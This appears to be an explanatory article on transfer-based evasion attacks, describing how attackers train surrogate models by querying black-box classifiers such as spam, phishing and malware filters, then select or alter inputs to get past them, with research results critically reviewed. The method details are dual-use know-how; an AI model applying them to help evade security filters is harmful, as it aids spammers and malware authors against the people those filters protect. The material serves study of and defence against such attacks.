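# Transfer-based evasion attacks: using a surrogate model to find inputs that a black-box classifier gets wrong

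## What is a transfer-based evasion attack?

A transfer-based evasion attack makes a trained classifier, the *target* T, give wrong answers without access to its inner workings. The attacker trains a second classifier to behave like T. This copy is the *surrogate* S, also called a "substitute" or "inferred classifier" in some papers. The attacker uses S to find inputs that T will probably get wrong, then sends them to T. An input that fools S *transfers* if it also fools T, and the attack's success depends on how often this happens.

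Spam filters were among the first classifiers that researchers attacked in this way. A spam filter labels each email "spam" or "not spam". The *true label* is the correct one, whether or not the filter gives it. To a spammer, the filter is usually a *black box*, meaning that the spammer can send emails and perhaps learn how the filter labeled them, but cannot inspect its parameters, training data or algorithm. Sending one email and getting the filter's answer is one *query*.

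### Scores, thresholds and the decision boundary

Before labeling an email, a filter computes a *score* between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the email looks like spam. Lowd and Meek explain in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) that the common statistical filters are essentially a list of weights and a cut-off. A word has a positive weight if it is more frequent in spam and a negative weight if it is more frequent in legitimate mail, and the filter adds up the weights of the words in the email.

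Take a toy filter with two features: $x_1$, the number of times the word "free" occurs in an email, and $x_2$, the number of times "meeting" occurs.

$$z = 2x_1 - x_2 - 3, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An email with three instances of "free" and no "meeting" has $z = 3$ and a score of 0.95. The *threshold* is the score at which the label switches. Suppose it is 0.5 and the filter blocks any email that scores 0.5 or higher as spam. It then blocks this email. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs that score exactly at the threshold. The score is 0.5 when $z = 0$, so the boundary is the straight line $2x_1 - x_2 = 3$. If the spammer types "meeting" three times at the foot of the email, the email lands on that line and the filter still blocks it. A fourth "meeting" lowers the score to 0.27, and the email goes through.

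A different spam email, with one "free" and no "meeting", scores 0.27, so the filter gets it wrong without the spammer changing anything.

Whoever runs the filter chooses the threshold. A higher threshold blocks less legitimate mail but lets more spam through. At 0.9, for example, a spam email with two instances of "free" (score 0.73) would get through. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) report this tradeoff in *Adversarial Classification*, using 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. When they treated blocking a legitimate message as ten times as bad as letting a spam message in, their filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. When they treated it as a thousand times as bad, the filter missed 165 spam messages and blocked one legitimate one.

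Suppose that the spammer cannot see the toy filter's weights and has trained a surrogate, whose weights are slightly different: $z_S = 1.8x_1 - 1.2x_2 - 2.6$. For the email with three instances of "free", adding "meeting" three times fools the surrogate (score 0.31), but the target still labels the email "spam". Adding it four times fools both. S and T give different labels to the email with three additions, and the share of inputs on which they differ is the *disagreement rate*. The attacker has a reason to push an email well past the surrogate's boundary, because the target's boundary may lie a little further on.

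### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

The toy spammer used an *evasion attack*, which causes errors in an already trained classifier only through the inputs it receives. In a *poisoning attack*, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the classifier learns to make errors. Spam filters are vulnerable to poisoning because many of them retrain on incoming mail. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make SpamBayes, a widely studied statistical filter, useless. They also showed that a more focused version of the attack can stop a victim from receiving particular emails.

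The older spam literature uses "poisoning" differently. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) applies the word to any padding of spam with innocent words, including padding meant only to get that one message delivered, which is now called evasion.

In *model extraction*, the attacker steals the model by querying it to recover its parameters or build a working copy. This doesn't require any email to be misclassified. But Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that attackers with limited knowledge can use extraction to learn more about their target before trying another attack. An attacker planning evasion can test emails privately on the stolen copy, and one planning poisoning can use it to test how a batch of corrupted training messages would change the weights.

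In a case made public in 2020, researchers applied the extraction-then-evasion sequence to a commercial email filter. The filter, made by the security company Proofpoint, wrote spam scores into the headers of emails, and an email to a non-existent address could bounce back with those headers attached. The researchers collected the scores, trained a copy of the scoring model and used the copy to work out what would earn an email a good score. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepted that all versions of the product were affected but rated the severity low. It objected that the copied score was an interim one, which the product did not use directly to block spam, and that most customers also ran a newer engine that updated in real time for each recipient. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards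 institute NIST, lists the case among demonstrations by researchers that led to no attacks in the wild.

### What the attacker knows

The Proofpoint researchers had access to scores. Other attackers have more information or much less, and the method they can use depends on how much they have.

| What the attacker has | Usual names | How the attacker can find an evading email |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the trained weights | white box; perfect knowledge | Calculate which changes lower the score most |
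| Scores and labels for emails of the attacker's choice | black box with soft-label (or "score-based") access | Watch the score move as the email changes, or train a surrogate on the scores |
| Labels only | black box with hard-label (or "decision-based") access | Search for the point where the label flips, or train a surrogate on the labels |
| No answers from the target, only similar data | transfer without queries | Train a surrogate on that data with the attacker's own labels |

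"Gray-box" cases fall between the white box and the black box. The attacker may know, for example, which features the filter uses and what type of algorithm it is, but not the weights. Biggio and Roli distinguish an attacker who lacks only the training data, and so trains the same algorithm on other data, from one who also doesn't know the algorithm and has to guess it.

Biggio and Roli are also sceptical of the claim that some attacks need no knowledge at all. Anyone who attacks a spam filter knows that it sorts email, and therefore roughly what its designers trained it on. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes to an input can affect the classifier's output. In Biggio and Roli's example, a malware detector monitors programs as they run, so padding a program with code that never executes won't change the detector's output.

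An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a surrogate. Methods that search on the target directly now typically take fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The advantage of a surrogate is that the target's operator can't see the search. Training one on the target's outputs also takes queries, but afterwards the attacker can test any number of emails on the surrogate without sending them to the target.

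### Selection and alteration

An attacker can use a surrogate in two ways. In a *selection attack*, the attacker scores existing emails with the surrogate and sends, unaltered, the ones that the target seems likely to get wrong. In an *alteration attack*, the attacker uses the surrogate to guide small changes that preserve an email's meaning or appearance, then sends the result. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make a model err, so the term covers the emails from both attacks.

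Most research concerns altered inputs, and standard definitions cover only those. Vassilev and colleagues write that evasion attacks require the modification of inputs, and Biggio and Roli define evasion as manipulating input data. But the recipient gets spam either way, whether the spammer rewrote an email to evade the filter or chose one the filter would already miss. Dalvi and colleagues' filter missed 94 spam messages, about a fifth of all the spam in the collection, and nobody had altered any of them to get them through. In a selection attack, the attacker tries to identify such messages in advance.

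Researchers usually judge an alteration attack by its *attack success rate*, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that the target misclassifies after they are altered. The rate excludes inputs that the target already misclassified, because the attack did not cause those errors.

Real attackers can alter inputs much more crudely than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe an analysis of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the analysts identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign of the optimisation methods common in research papers.

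### The spam-filter attacks of 2004

Many spam filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a method that estimates from past mail how much more often each word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and combines the evidence as if the words were independent. An obvious way to evade such a filter was to add innocent words to the spam. In January 2004, at a conference at MIT, John Graham-Cumming reported trying this in two ways on his own filter, POPFile. He first padded a short spam message with random words, which got 0.04% of the messages delivered. He then included a web bug in each message, a remote image that signals back to the sender when a mail program loads it, and used the results to train a second Bayesian filter on the random words. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam message past POPFile.

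That second filter worked as a surrogate, although it wasn't called one. It took a lot of resources to train, and Graham-Cumming himself called the attack impractical because the attacker gets no labels from a mail program that blocks remote images.

Later in 2004, Dalvi and colleagues treated the spammer's problem as optimisation, in which the attacker looks for the changes that take the email across the boundary with the least effort. Their attacker knew the filter completely and could add up to 20 words to each email. The filter caught 387 of the 481 spam messages before the additions and none after them. When the attacker could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms, the filter missed 408 of the 481. A filter designed to counter the attacker's best move missed only 93 under the word-adding attack, but the design required information about how much effort each change took and what strategy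 the attacker used. In a further experiment, the two sides took turns, and the attacker no longer worked from the real filter. At the end of each round, the attacker trained a naive Bayes copy on the filter's outputs and aimed the next alterations at the copy, which performed about as well as the filter itself.

An early test from the same year showed that a weakness in one filter need not exist in another. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu made 1,000 random variations of a short spam message by adding common English words, then ran them through two filters. With 100 added words, SpamBayes passed 943 of the variations as legitimate mail and labelled the rest unsure. CRM114, another statistical filter, passed none. The test used only one original spam message, and critics objected that the emails had very little header information, which real filters rely on heavily.

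Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of full knowledge unrealistic and asked what an attacker could do with queries alone. Their attacker only needs to find one email that passes the filter and stays close to the original spam, which doesn't require a perfect model of the filter. In their work on "good words", they tested how much feedback helps an attacker, using filters trained on mail that Hotmail users had labelled. An attacker who could send test messages got half of the currently blocked spam through by adding 30 words.

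An attacker could still do well without feedback from the filter. Lowd and Meek compared how often words occur in public collections of English text with how often they occur in a public archive of spam, and ranked the words by the ratio. This is close to how naive Bayes computes its weights, so the ranked list is effectively a surrogate filter trained on similar data. News articles were the best collection against the naive Bayes filter, where 112 words were enough to get the median blocked message through. But they were the worst collection against the other filter, a maximum-entropy model (a linear filter that learns its weights in a different way), where the same approach needed 735 words. With Usenet messages, it needed 149.

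### Evasion through a copy of the target

The filters in the experiments by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek were linear. Like the toy filter, they had a straight boundary, and a given word always pushed the score the same way. There was some hope that classifiers with curved boundaries would be harder to evade. Biggio and Roli recount that when Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files in 2013, which had a curved boundary, only 0.025% of the files evaded it. However, their attack was suited to linear classifiers.

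In the same year Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, built an attack for curved boundaries. It rests on the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. The attacker moves the input step by step the opposite way. Written out, the attacker looks for the input $x$ that solves

$$\min_{x}\ \hat{g}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

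where $x^0$ is the original malicious file, $d$ measures how much the attacker has changed it, and $\hat{g}$ is the score that the attacker can compute, with lower values meaning "more legitimate". An attacker with full knowledge uses the target's own score. Everyone else uses a surrogate's. The attacker does not stop at the boundary, because a small shift in the threshold would then undo the attack, but drives the score as low as the limit on changes allows.

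They tested this on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's internal structure. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing them tends to break the file. The targets were neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM places its boundary to leave the widest possible margin between the two classes; some of the SVMs had straight boundaries and some had curved ones. Each target was trained on 500 files and used a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files. The surrogate was trained on only 100 files, labeled by the target.

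An attacker with full knowledge could almost always evade the linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The SVMs with curved boundaries were harder to evade, though far from safe. An attacker who had only the surrogate was just slightly less likely to succeed.

Neural networks at first looked much more robust. Their score was nearly flat far from the boundary, so the search had no gradient to follow and stalled after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues added what they called a mimicry term, an extra reward for resembling known harmless files. The attack then worked on the networks too, both with full knowledge and through the surrogate. Against the linear SVM, the same term hindered the attack because the search took a less direct route and used up more changes.

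Biggio and Roli describe this as the first experiment to show that adversarial examples can transfer, "at least in a gray-box setting". That qualification matters because the attacker knew the features and the type of algorithm, and the surrogate's 100 files came from the same small collection as the target's. According to a footnote, surrogates trained on the true labels did about as well as those trained on the labels the target assigned, because the target classified nearly every file correctly. This makes the result look more general, since an attacker with similar data may not need to query a target that accurate.

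## How can an attacker copy a classifier that returns only labels?

Biggio and colleagues could train a surrogate on true labels because their PDF detectors were almost always right. When a target makes more mistakes, its labels differ from the true ones more often, and an attacker who wants a copy that repeats those mistakes needs the target's own answers. The attacker can get them in a loop:

1. Collect inputs of the kind that the target handles, such as emails or tweets. They don't need labels.
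2. Send them to the target and record the label that comes back for each.
3. Train the surrogate on these pairs, treating the target's labels as correct.
4. Choose or construct new inputs, usually with the surrogate's help, and return to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

A label shows which side of the target's decision boundary an input is on, but not how far the input is from the boundary. The attacker has to make up for this by sending more queries or choosing them well.

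### Agreeing with the target and being right

To check the copy, the attacker sends the target some inputs that played no part in the training and counts how often S and T differ. With two classes, there are three disagreement rates:

$$d_1=\frac{\#\{T=1,\ S=2\}}{\#\{T=1\}},\qquad d_2=\frac{\#\{T=2,\ S=1\}}{\#\{T=2\}},\qquad d=\frac{\#\{S\neq T\}}{\#\{\text{all inputs}\}}$$

The first is the rate among inputs the target puts in class 1, the second is the rate among those it puts in class 2, and $d$ is the overall rate. Some papers report agreement, $1-d$, instead. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019) note in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* that agreement doesn't depend on the true label.

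Suppose a spam filter is right about 90% of emails and a surrogate disagrees with it on 13%. If the surrogate differs from the filter only where the filter is right, the surrogate is right about 77% of emails. If it instead corrects all of the filter's mistakes and adds a few of its own, it is right about 97%. The second surrogate is much more accurate, but it is useless for finding spam that the filter lets through, because it makes none of the filter's errors. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of AI decisions, warns that a surrogate can have high accuracy but low agreement with its target.

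### A text service with 1,000 free calls a day

Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018), in *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, copied an online classifier from DatumBox that labeled text "subjective" or "objective". A free account allowed 1,000 calls a day. They collected labels for 10,000 tweets, which takes ten days at that rate, and used half to train the surrogate and half to test it. The surrogate was a small neural network whose only input was how often each of the 2,000 most common words occurred in a tweet.

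The network disagreed with DatumBox on 12.82% of the tweets that DatumBox labelled subjective and 12.88% of those it labelled objective. These figures are probably slightly lower than they would be on new tweets, because Shi and colleagues chose the network's settings to minimise disagreement on the test tweets.

Shi and colleagues then repeated this with 100 training tweets and 100 test tweets, and the disagreement rates rose to 33.78% for subjective tweets and 30.77% for objective ones. Those percentages imply that the surrogate disagreed on 25 of 74 subjective tweets and 8 of 26 objective tweets, or 33 in all. A surrogate that called every tweet subjective would have disagreed only on the 26 objective tweets, so a useless copy can look good if it is judged by the overall rate alone. Shi and colleagues guarded against this by tuning the surrogate to minimize the higher of the two class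 rates.

### Choosing queries near the threshold

They got more out of each query by using *active learning*, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labeled. For example, a filter might block any email with more than a certain number of links, and the attacker might know only that this number is between 0 and 1,023. The attacker can find the number in ten queries by testing the middle of the remaining range each time, whereas ten random queries would usually leave more than a hundred possibilities.

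A real classifier has thousands of features, and the attacker doesn't know where its boundary is, so they use the surrogate's boundary as a guess. Shi and colleagues ran random tweets through their surrogate, which they had trained on 100 tweets. They sent DatumBox those that scored close to the surrogate's threshold, then retrained the surrogate on the larger set. Even in the biggest run, they sent 1,007 of the 2,000 tweets they screened. For comparison, they trained other surrogates on the same number of random tweets.

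| Training tweets | Queries near the threshold: disagreements on 74 subjective + 26 objective tweets | Random queries: disagreements on the same tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 324 | 21 + 7 | 23 + 8 |
| 679 | 18 + 6 | 22 + 8 |
| 1,107 | 14 + 5 | 23 + 8 |

The gain in the last row, about 19% against 31%, was measured on only the original 100 tweets. On the objective ones, 19.23% against 30.77% is 5 errors against 8. On all 100 it is 19 against 31, a gap that would only just reach the usual standard for statistical significance if the two surrogates had faced separate test sets of this size.

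The surrogate trained on random tweets also performed suspiciously badly. Going from 100 to 1,107 tweets reduced its disagreements only from 33 to 31, although 5,000 tweets had lowered the disagreement rate to about 13% in the first experiment. Shi and colleagues don't explain this. If something other than the random selection made this surrogate worse, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of choosing which tweets to use.

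### Copying with public text

Pal and colleagues tested active learning on a larger scale, against text classifiers they had trained themselves. Their attacker had no text from the target's field, so it queried the target with sentences from Wikipedia. The targets classified movie reviews as positive or negative (one dataset contained single sentences and another full IMDB reviews), news by topic, and questions by type. The attacker received only labels, but it had an advantage because its surrogate had the same design as the target.

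One selection rule, like Shi and colleagues', picked the sentences about which the surrogate was least certain. These sentences may all resemble each other, so the attacker may use many queries to get much the same answer. To reduce this repetition, another rule, *k-center*, picked sentences whose surrogate scores differed as much as possible from those of sentences already sent. The table gives disagreement rates calculated from the agreement figures in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*.

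| Queries sent | Review sentences | IMDB reviews | News topics | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random Wikipedia sentences | 23.6% | 28.3% | 25.5% | 47.0% |
| 10,000 chosen by k-center | 22.9% | 22.3% | 24.1% | 43.2% |
| 30,000 random Wikipedia sentences | 17.6% | 20.8% | 15.8% | 39.6% |
| 30,000 chosen by k-center | 16.0% | 17.1% | 14.0% | 28.2% |
| All 89,000 Wikipedia sentences | 13.8% | 13.6% | 9.9% | 22.2% |
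| 100,000 texts of random words | 24.2% | 46.8% | 64.5% | 78.4% |

Choosing queries with active learning helped in all eight comparisons here, but the gain was less than four percentage points in six of them. The largest gain, 11 points, was on the question classifier, whose test set had only 500 questions. Tripling the number of queries usually helped more than choosing them. So active learning probably saves queries, but the 12-point gain on DatumBox looks like the high end of what an attacker should expect.

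Querying with random words worked badly on three of the four targets. Pal and colleagues attribute this to a problem they saw in their image experiments, where the target gave nearly all random noise the same label. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits labeled 96% of the noise images "6". An attacker who sends such inputs hardly ever sees the other labels, so the surrogate can't learn them.

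The published version of the work, *ACTIVETHIEF* (2020), also compares attackers who see only labels with attackers who see scores. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a copy made with 10,000 queries that returned labels disagreed with the original classifier on 36% of inputs, compared with 23% when the queries returned scores. The label-only attacker needed about 30,000 queries to do as well, and the same was true for a traffic-sign classifier.

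### Training on invented tweets

An attacker can also save queries by generating artificial training data and never sending it to the target. In *Generative Adversarial Networks for Black-Box API Attacks with Limited Training Data*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2019) again targeted DatumBox, using 100 labeled tweets and a *generative adversarial network* (GAN). A GAN consists of two competing neural networks. The generator produces artificial examples and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, so the generator's output gradually becomes more realistic. Their GAN could produce an example for a given label. It produced only lists of word features, but the attacker doesn't need readable text to train a surrogate.

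With the 100 real tweets alone, the surrogate disagreed with DatumBox on 45.0% of 500 test tweets. Adding 50 artificial examples cut this to 31.2%, and adding 100 cut it to 27.4%. Beyond that, disagreement rose unevenly, reaching 31.8% with 300 artificial examples.

Shi and colleagues say this happens because DatumBox never assigned the artificial examples' labels. The generator makes an example to fit the label "objective", but DatumBox might have classified it as subjective. With 300 artificial examples and 100 real ones, three-quarters of the training data has such labels, and the errors start to outweigh the benefit. The generator also learned only from the same 100 tweets, so it can't add new information about DatumBox's decision boundary.

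It is hard to say how much the GAN contributed, because the surrogate it improved was so poor. The class rates imply 305 subjective and 195 objective test tweets, so always answering "subjective" would have given 39% disagreement, compared with the surrogate's 45%. In the 2018 paper, a surrogate trained on only 100 real tweets had 33% disagreement, though on a smaller test set. Shi and colleagues compare their 27.4% with the similar 25.8% they got from 3,000 real tweets, but 25.8% is itself a weak result, since the earlier surrogate reached 13% with 5,000 real tweets. The later rise from 27.4% to 31.8% is also less certain than the initial gain, because it is a difference of 22 tweets out of 500.

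### Inventing the queries

In the best-known copying attack, the attacker makes up inputs and does send them to the target. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, start with a very small set of images, get the target to label them and train a first, poor surrogate. They then make a new image from each old one. For every pixel, they calculate whether brightening it would raise or lower the surrogate's score for the label that the target gave, and they shift the pixel a small step in the direction that raises the score. If $D_k$ is the training set after $k$ rounds, the next one is

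$$D_{k+1}=D_k\cup\{\,x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x S_{T(x)}(x)) : x\in D_k\,\}$$

where $S_{T(x)}(x)$ is the surrogate's score for the target's label, $\nabla_x$ is its gradient, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the plus or minus sign for each pixel, and $\lambda$ is the step, usually 0.1 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The idea is that the surrogate's output changes quickly in these directions, so that is where it most needs more labels. The target labels the new images, the attacker retrains, and the cycle starts again. Because the set doubles each time, 100 images become 6,400 queries after six rounds.

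When the surrogate is ready, the attacker alters ordinary images to fool it, using the *fast gradient sign method*:

$$x^{*}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x c(x,y))$$

Here $c$ measures how wrong the surrogate is about an image $x$ with label $y$. The attacker changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases $c$, then sends the altered images to the target.

Papernot and colleagues tried this on handwritten-digit classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They uploaded the training data themselves, but each company's system built the model automatically and they could not look inside it. The MetaMind model classified 94.97% of unaltered digits correctly. After the digits were altered using a surrogate, with $\varepsilon=0.3$, it misclassified 84.24%. That surrogate started from 150 images from the same public collection as the target's training data. A second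 surrogate started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, and the MetaMind model misclassified 78.72% of the images altered using it.

The Amazon and Google models correctly classified 92% of unaltered digits. The researchers compared neural-network surrogates with logistic-regression surrogates in attacks on both models. Logistic regression is the linear type of model that the toy spam filter uses.

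| Queries to train the surrogate | Amazon: neural network | Amazon: logistic regression | Google: neural network | Google: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with the refinements described below | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These figures are the shares of all altered images that the target got wrong. They slightly overstate the attack's success rate because they include the roughly 5% to 8% that the target would have got wrong anyway. More importantly, $\varepsilon=0.3$ is a big alteration, changing every pixel by nearly a third of the range from black to white, though Papernot and colleagues think people can still recognise the digits. When they tested a target on their own computer, 85% of altered images fooled it at $\varepsilon=0.5$, but only 22% did at 0.25.

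In an alteration attack, a surrogate can misclassify many inputs and still alter images in a direction that fools the target. The surrogate that began with trackpad digits recognised only 67% of the test digits, yet its altered images fooled the target nearly as often as those from the surrogate that recognised 81%. With traffic signs, altered images from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71%. A selection attack relies much more directly on the surrogate's scores for individual inputs.

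The method suits images better than text. Any small change to the pixels gives another image that the attacker can send, but a small change to a list of word counts might add 0.1 to the count for "meeting", and the counts in a real email are whole numbers.

### When the surrogate is a different type of model

The attacker in these experiments often doesn't know what type of model the target is. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained five types of target on the same digits and tried to copy each one, starting from 100 images.

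Neural networks made the best surrogates. They disagreed with the target on 11% of test digits when the target was a neural network or logistic regression. The rate was 14% for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by looking up the most similar training images, and 16% for an SVM. It rose to 39% for a decision tree, which reaches a label through a series of yes-or-no questions. The researchers suggest that trees are harder to copy because their output jumps instead of changing smoothly.

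Logistic regression surrogates disagreed with a logistic regression target on 16% of digits, with an SVM on 18%, with a neural network on 31%, and with a decision tree on 66%. SVM surrogates copied other types of classifier little better than random guessing would. They disagreed with the neural network and the logistic regression on 88% of digits, while random guessing among ten digits would disagree on 90%.

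An attacker who doesn't know what type of model the target is should therefore start with a neural network, but the network's size and layout also matter. In one of Pal and colleagues' experiments with pictures of clothing, a surrogate with the same layout as the target labelled 16% of images differently from the target, compared with 27% for a surrogate with one fewer block of layers.

The 2016 paper also describes the two refinements that appear in the table of hosted models. The first reverses the direction of the pixel steps every few rounds, which cut a neural-network surrogate's disagreement with a neural-network target from 22% to 11%. The second stops the doubling after three rounds. From then on, the attacker extends only 400 randomly chosen images per round, so ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400, but disagreement goes back up to 17%.

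### What a copy costs now

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) go beyond a working imitation and recover a neural network's actual weights from labels alone. Their attacker takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them to find a point on the decision boundary. The attacker then follows the boundary until it bends. In the type of network they study, the boundary is made up of flat pieces and bends where an internal unit switches on or off. With enough bends, the attacker can calculate the weights layer by layer.

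The attack worked, but the target networks were tiny. Copying a network with four hidden layers of 16 units took about 5 billion queries, and copying one with six layers took about 106 billion. Sending 5 billion queries through DatumBox's free account would take more than 13,000 years. The attacker must also know the network's layout and be able to send any numbers as input. The copies agreed with their targets on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs, but those inputs were random noise, not the images that the networks had learned to classify.

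Larger networks may be even harder to copy. Earlier work had suggested that the work required for such an attack grows only polynomially with the size of the network, that is, no faster than some fixed power of it. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), by the same three researchers, shows that this doesn't always hold. The attacker can't directly measure a unit that is almost always on until it switches off, and finding an input that switches it off gets exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. In some cases, the researchers avoided this problem by working out the missing weights from later layers.

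There is no standard number of queries for making an approximate copy. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) allowed the attacker only 500 queries in one experiment, and it stresses that a measure of a copy's quality means little without the query limit. To study the question more rigorously, some theorists now compare an attacker who must choose each query in turn with an ideal one who knows the target in advance and uses as few queries as possible, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

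*SoK* recommends that researchers publish the whole curve of agreement against number of queries. It does not rank extraction methods across papers because the experiments differ in too many ways, including the attacker's data and the type of surrogate. For example, Shi and colleagues reached 19% disagreement on tweets with a surrogate trained on 1,107 tweets, while Pal and colleagues reached 17% on IMDB movie reviews with a surrogate trained on 30,000 Wikipedia sentences and no movie reviews.

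## How does the surrogate's confidence pick the inputs, and how much can that achieve?

In a selection attack, the surrogate's scores decide which inputs the attacker sends to the target. *Evasion and causative attacks with adversarial deep learning* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2017) proposed choosing inputs that score close to the surrogate's decision boundary, because the target is more likely to get those wrong.

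Shi and colleagues measure the surrogate's confidence by how far a score lies from the threshold. In their attack on DatumBox, the surrogate gives a tweet label 1 (subjective) if it scores below the threshold and label 2 (objective) otherwise. The attack works as follows:

1. Collect a large pool of unlabeled tweets.
2. Run them all through the surrogate and record the scores.
3. To cause as many errors as possible of either kind, take the tweets that score closest to the threshold, on both sides of it.
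4. To get subjective tweets labeled objective, take only tweets that the surrogate labels objective, and again choose those closest to the threshold. For the opposite error, do the same with tweets it labels subjective.
5. Send the chosen tweets to the target unaltered.

The threshold need not be 0.5. One of the surrogates that Shi and colleagues trained had a threshold of 0.17, so tweets scoring 0.16 and 0.18 would both suit an attacker who wants errors of any kind. Only the tweet scoring 0.18 would suit an attacker who wants subjective tweets labeled objective. A tweet scoring 0.5 would be a poor choice for either attacker because it is far from the threshold. Shi and colleagues set the threshold to balance the disagreement rates for the two labels, and it was probably low because only about a quarter of the test tweets were objective.

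### The missing measurement

According to the abstract of the 2017 paper, the attack can "significantly increase the error" of text and image classifiers. The abstract gives no figure, so the increase could be as small as a few percentage points.

The two later papers on DatumBox, from 2018 and 2019, describe the same rule but give no results for it. Shi and colleagues explain that measuring the attack requires the true labels, which the attacker doesn't have. They reported results for a poisoning attack that uses the same scores in the opposite way. In the 2018 version, the attacker took 1,000 samples, switched the labels of the 5% with the highest scores and the 5% with the lowest, and submitted them as training data. The retrained classifier's labels differed from the original's on 48% of samples. This measurement didn't require true labels because it only compares the classifier's answers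 before and after retraining.

The attacker doesn't know enough to check the results, but the researchers could have checked them by asking people to read some of the tweets. If the target got 35% of selected tweets wrong and 10% of random ones, 100 tweets of each kind would be enough to show the difference. Reliably detecting a much smaller difference, such as 12% versus 10%, would take nearly 4,000 of each.

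Another difficulty is that people may also disagree about the right label for tweets near the boundary. "The new bridge is finally open" reports a fact, but "finally" hints at impatience. If the target labels it objective and a human reader labels it subjective, that counts as an error, but it would do little harm.

### What the surrogate is unsure about

The rule assumes that an input the surrogate finds difficult is one the target will probably get wrong. But the surrogate learned from the target's labels, so its score is an estimate of what the target will say. If $Y$ is the true label of a tweet $x$, then

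$$S(x)\approx P(T(x)=2), \qquad\text{but the attacker wants to know}\qquad P(T(x)\neq Y).$$

The surrogate's training data contains no information about $Y$, except insofar as the target is usually right.

The surrogate's uncertainty doesn't always coincide with the target's errors. Suppose that DatumBox labels nearly every tweet containing the word "fact" as objective, and the surrogate has learned this. The surrogate will confidently predict "objective" for "Fact: this is the worst film ever made", so the rule won't select the tweet even though the target mislabels it. Now suppose that the word "sublime" wasn't in the surrogate's training data. The surrogate may have low confidence on "Sublime cooking". If so, the rule selects that tweet, but the attacker gains nothing because the target correctly labels it subjective.

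A score can be close to the threshold for at least three reasons:

- **The input is near the target's own boundary.** If the target is reasonably good, these inputs are hard to classify and it often gets them wrong.
- **The surrogate has seen too few similar inputs.** The target may have seen thousands of them and have no difficulty.
- **The surrogate lacks the relevant features.** The 2018 surrogate only counted the 2,000 most common words. Two tweets made up of rarer words look identical to it and get the same score, even if the target has no trouble telling them apart.

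Only the first kind of uncertainty is direct evidence that the target will err. The second can be indirect evidence if the attacker and the target's designers drew on similar text, because inputs that are rare in one collection may be rare in the other. An attacker who has labels for only 100 tweets should expect much of the surrogate's uncertainty to be of the second kind. *DeepGD* (2023), which presents a method for choosing test inputs for neural networks, notes that a model is more likely to misclassify inputs about which it is uncertain, but that its own uncertainty is unreliable if it has had too little training.

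Active learning uses the same scores. The attacker sends DatumBox tweets near the threshold to learn its answers, and treats those answers as correct. In the evasion attack, the attacker sends the same kind of tweet but hopes that DatumBox's answer is wrong. A tweet can serve both purposes, but the surrogate's doubt is a much better reason to collect DatumBox's label than to expect that label to be wrong.

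More training data should make the rule work better. A target normally gives the same input the same label every time, so a perfect copy with the same features would be uncertain only about exactly where the boundary lies. As the surrogate improves, it should be uncertain about fewer inputs, and those inputs should lie closer to the target's boundary.

### Why the error rate approaches one half

Even an attacker who knew exactly where the target's boundary was could achieve only so much by choosing inputs close to it. Take all the inputs that look the same to the target, such as tweets with identical word counts. It has to give them all the same label. Let $p$ be the share whose true label is 1. If the target answers "1", it is wrong about $1-p$ of them, and if it answers "2", it is wrong about $p$ of them. A target that always gives the likelier label therefore has the error rate

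$$e(x)=\min(p,\,1-p)\le\tfrac12.$$

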